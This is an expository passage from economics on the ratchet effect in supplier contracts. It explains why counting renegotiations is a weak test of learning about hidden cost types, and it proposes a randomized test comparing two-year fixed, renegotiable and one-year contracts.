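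Counting renegotiations is also a poor test of learning, because parties never revise a renegotiation-proof contract. Shocks and gaps in the contract are harder to plan for, so they may account for most observed revisions even where hidden types strongly influence the contracts.

Researchers can therefore learn more from what agents do before the terms change. If agents hide their types, low-cost agents should produce less when they expect the principal to use the information and more when a contract protects them. The experiments by Cardella and Depew and by Fugger and colleagues compare these two cases directly. In a market, contract length is rarely random. A buyer may offer long contracts to suppliers she already knows well, and a cautious supplier may accept a low price in return for a long one, so a simple comparison of long and short contracts would mix these effects with the effect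 of contract length.

A large buyer could run a better test by randomly assigning new suppliers to three kinds of contract: one with fixed terms for two years, one that the parties can change by agreement after the first year, and one that expires after a year. An independent auditor would measure each supplier's costs but keep the results from the buyer until the test ended. If low-cost suppliers chose small first-year orders most often under the one-year contracts, the ratchet effect would be the likely reason, because shocks and political changes would affect all three groups alike. The fixed terms would be the hardest to maintain, since courts do not enforce a ban on renegotiation.
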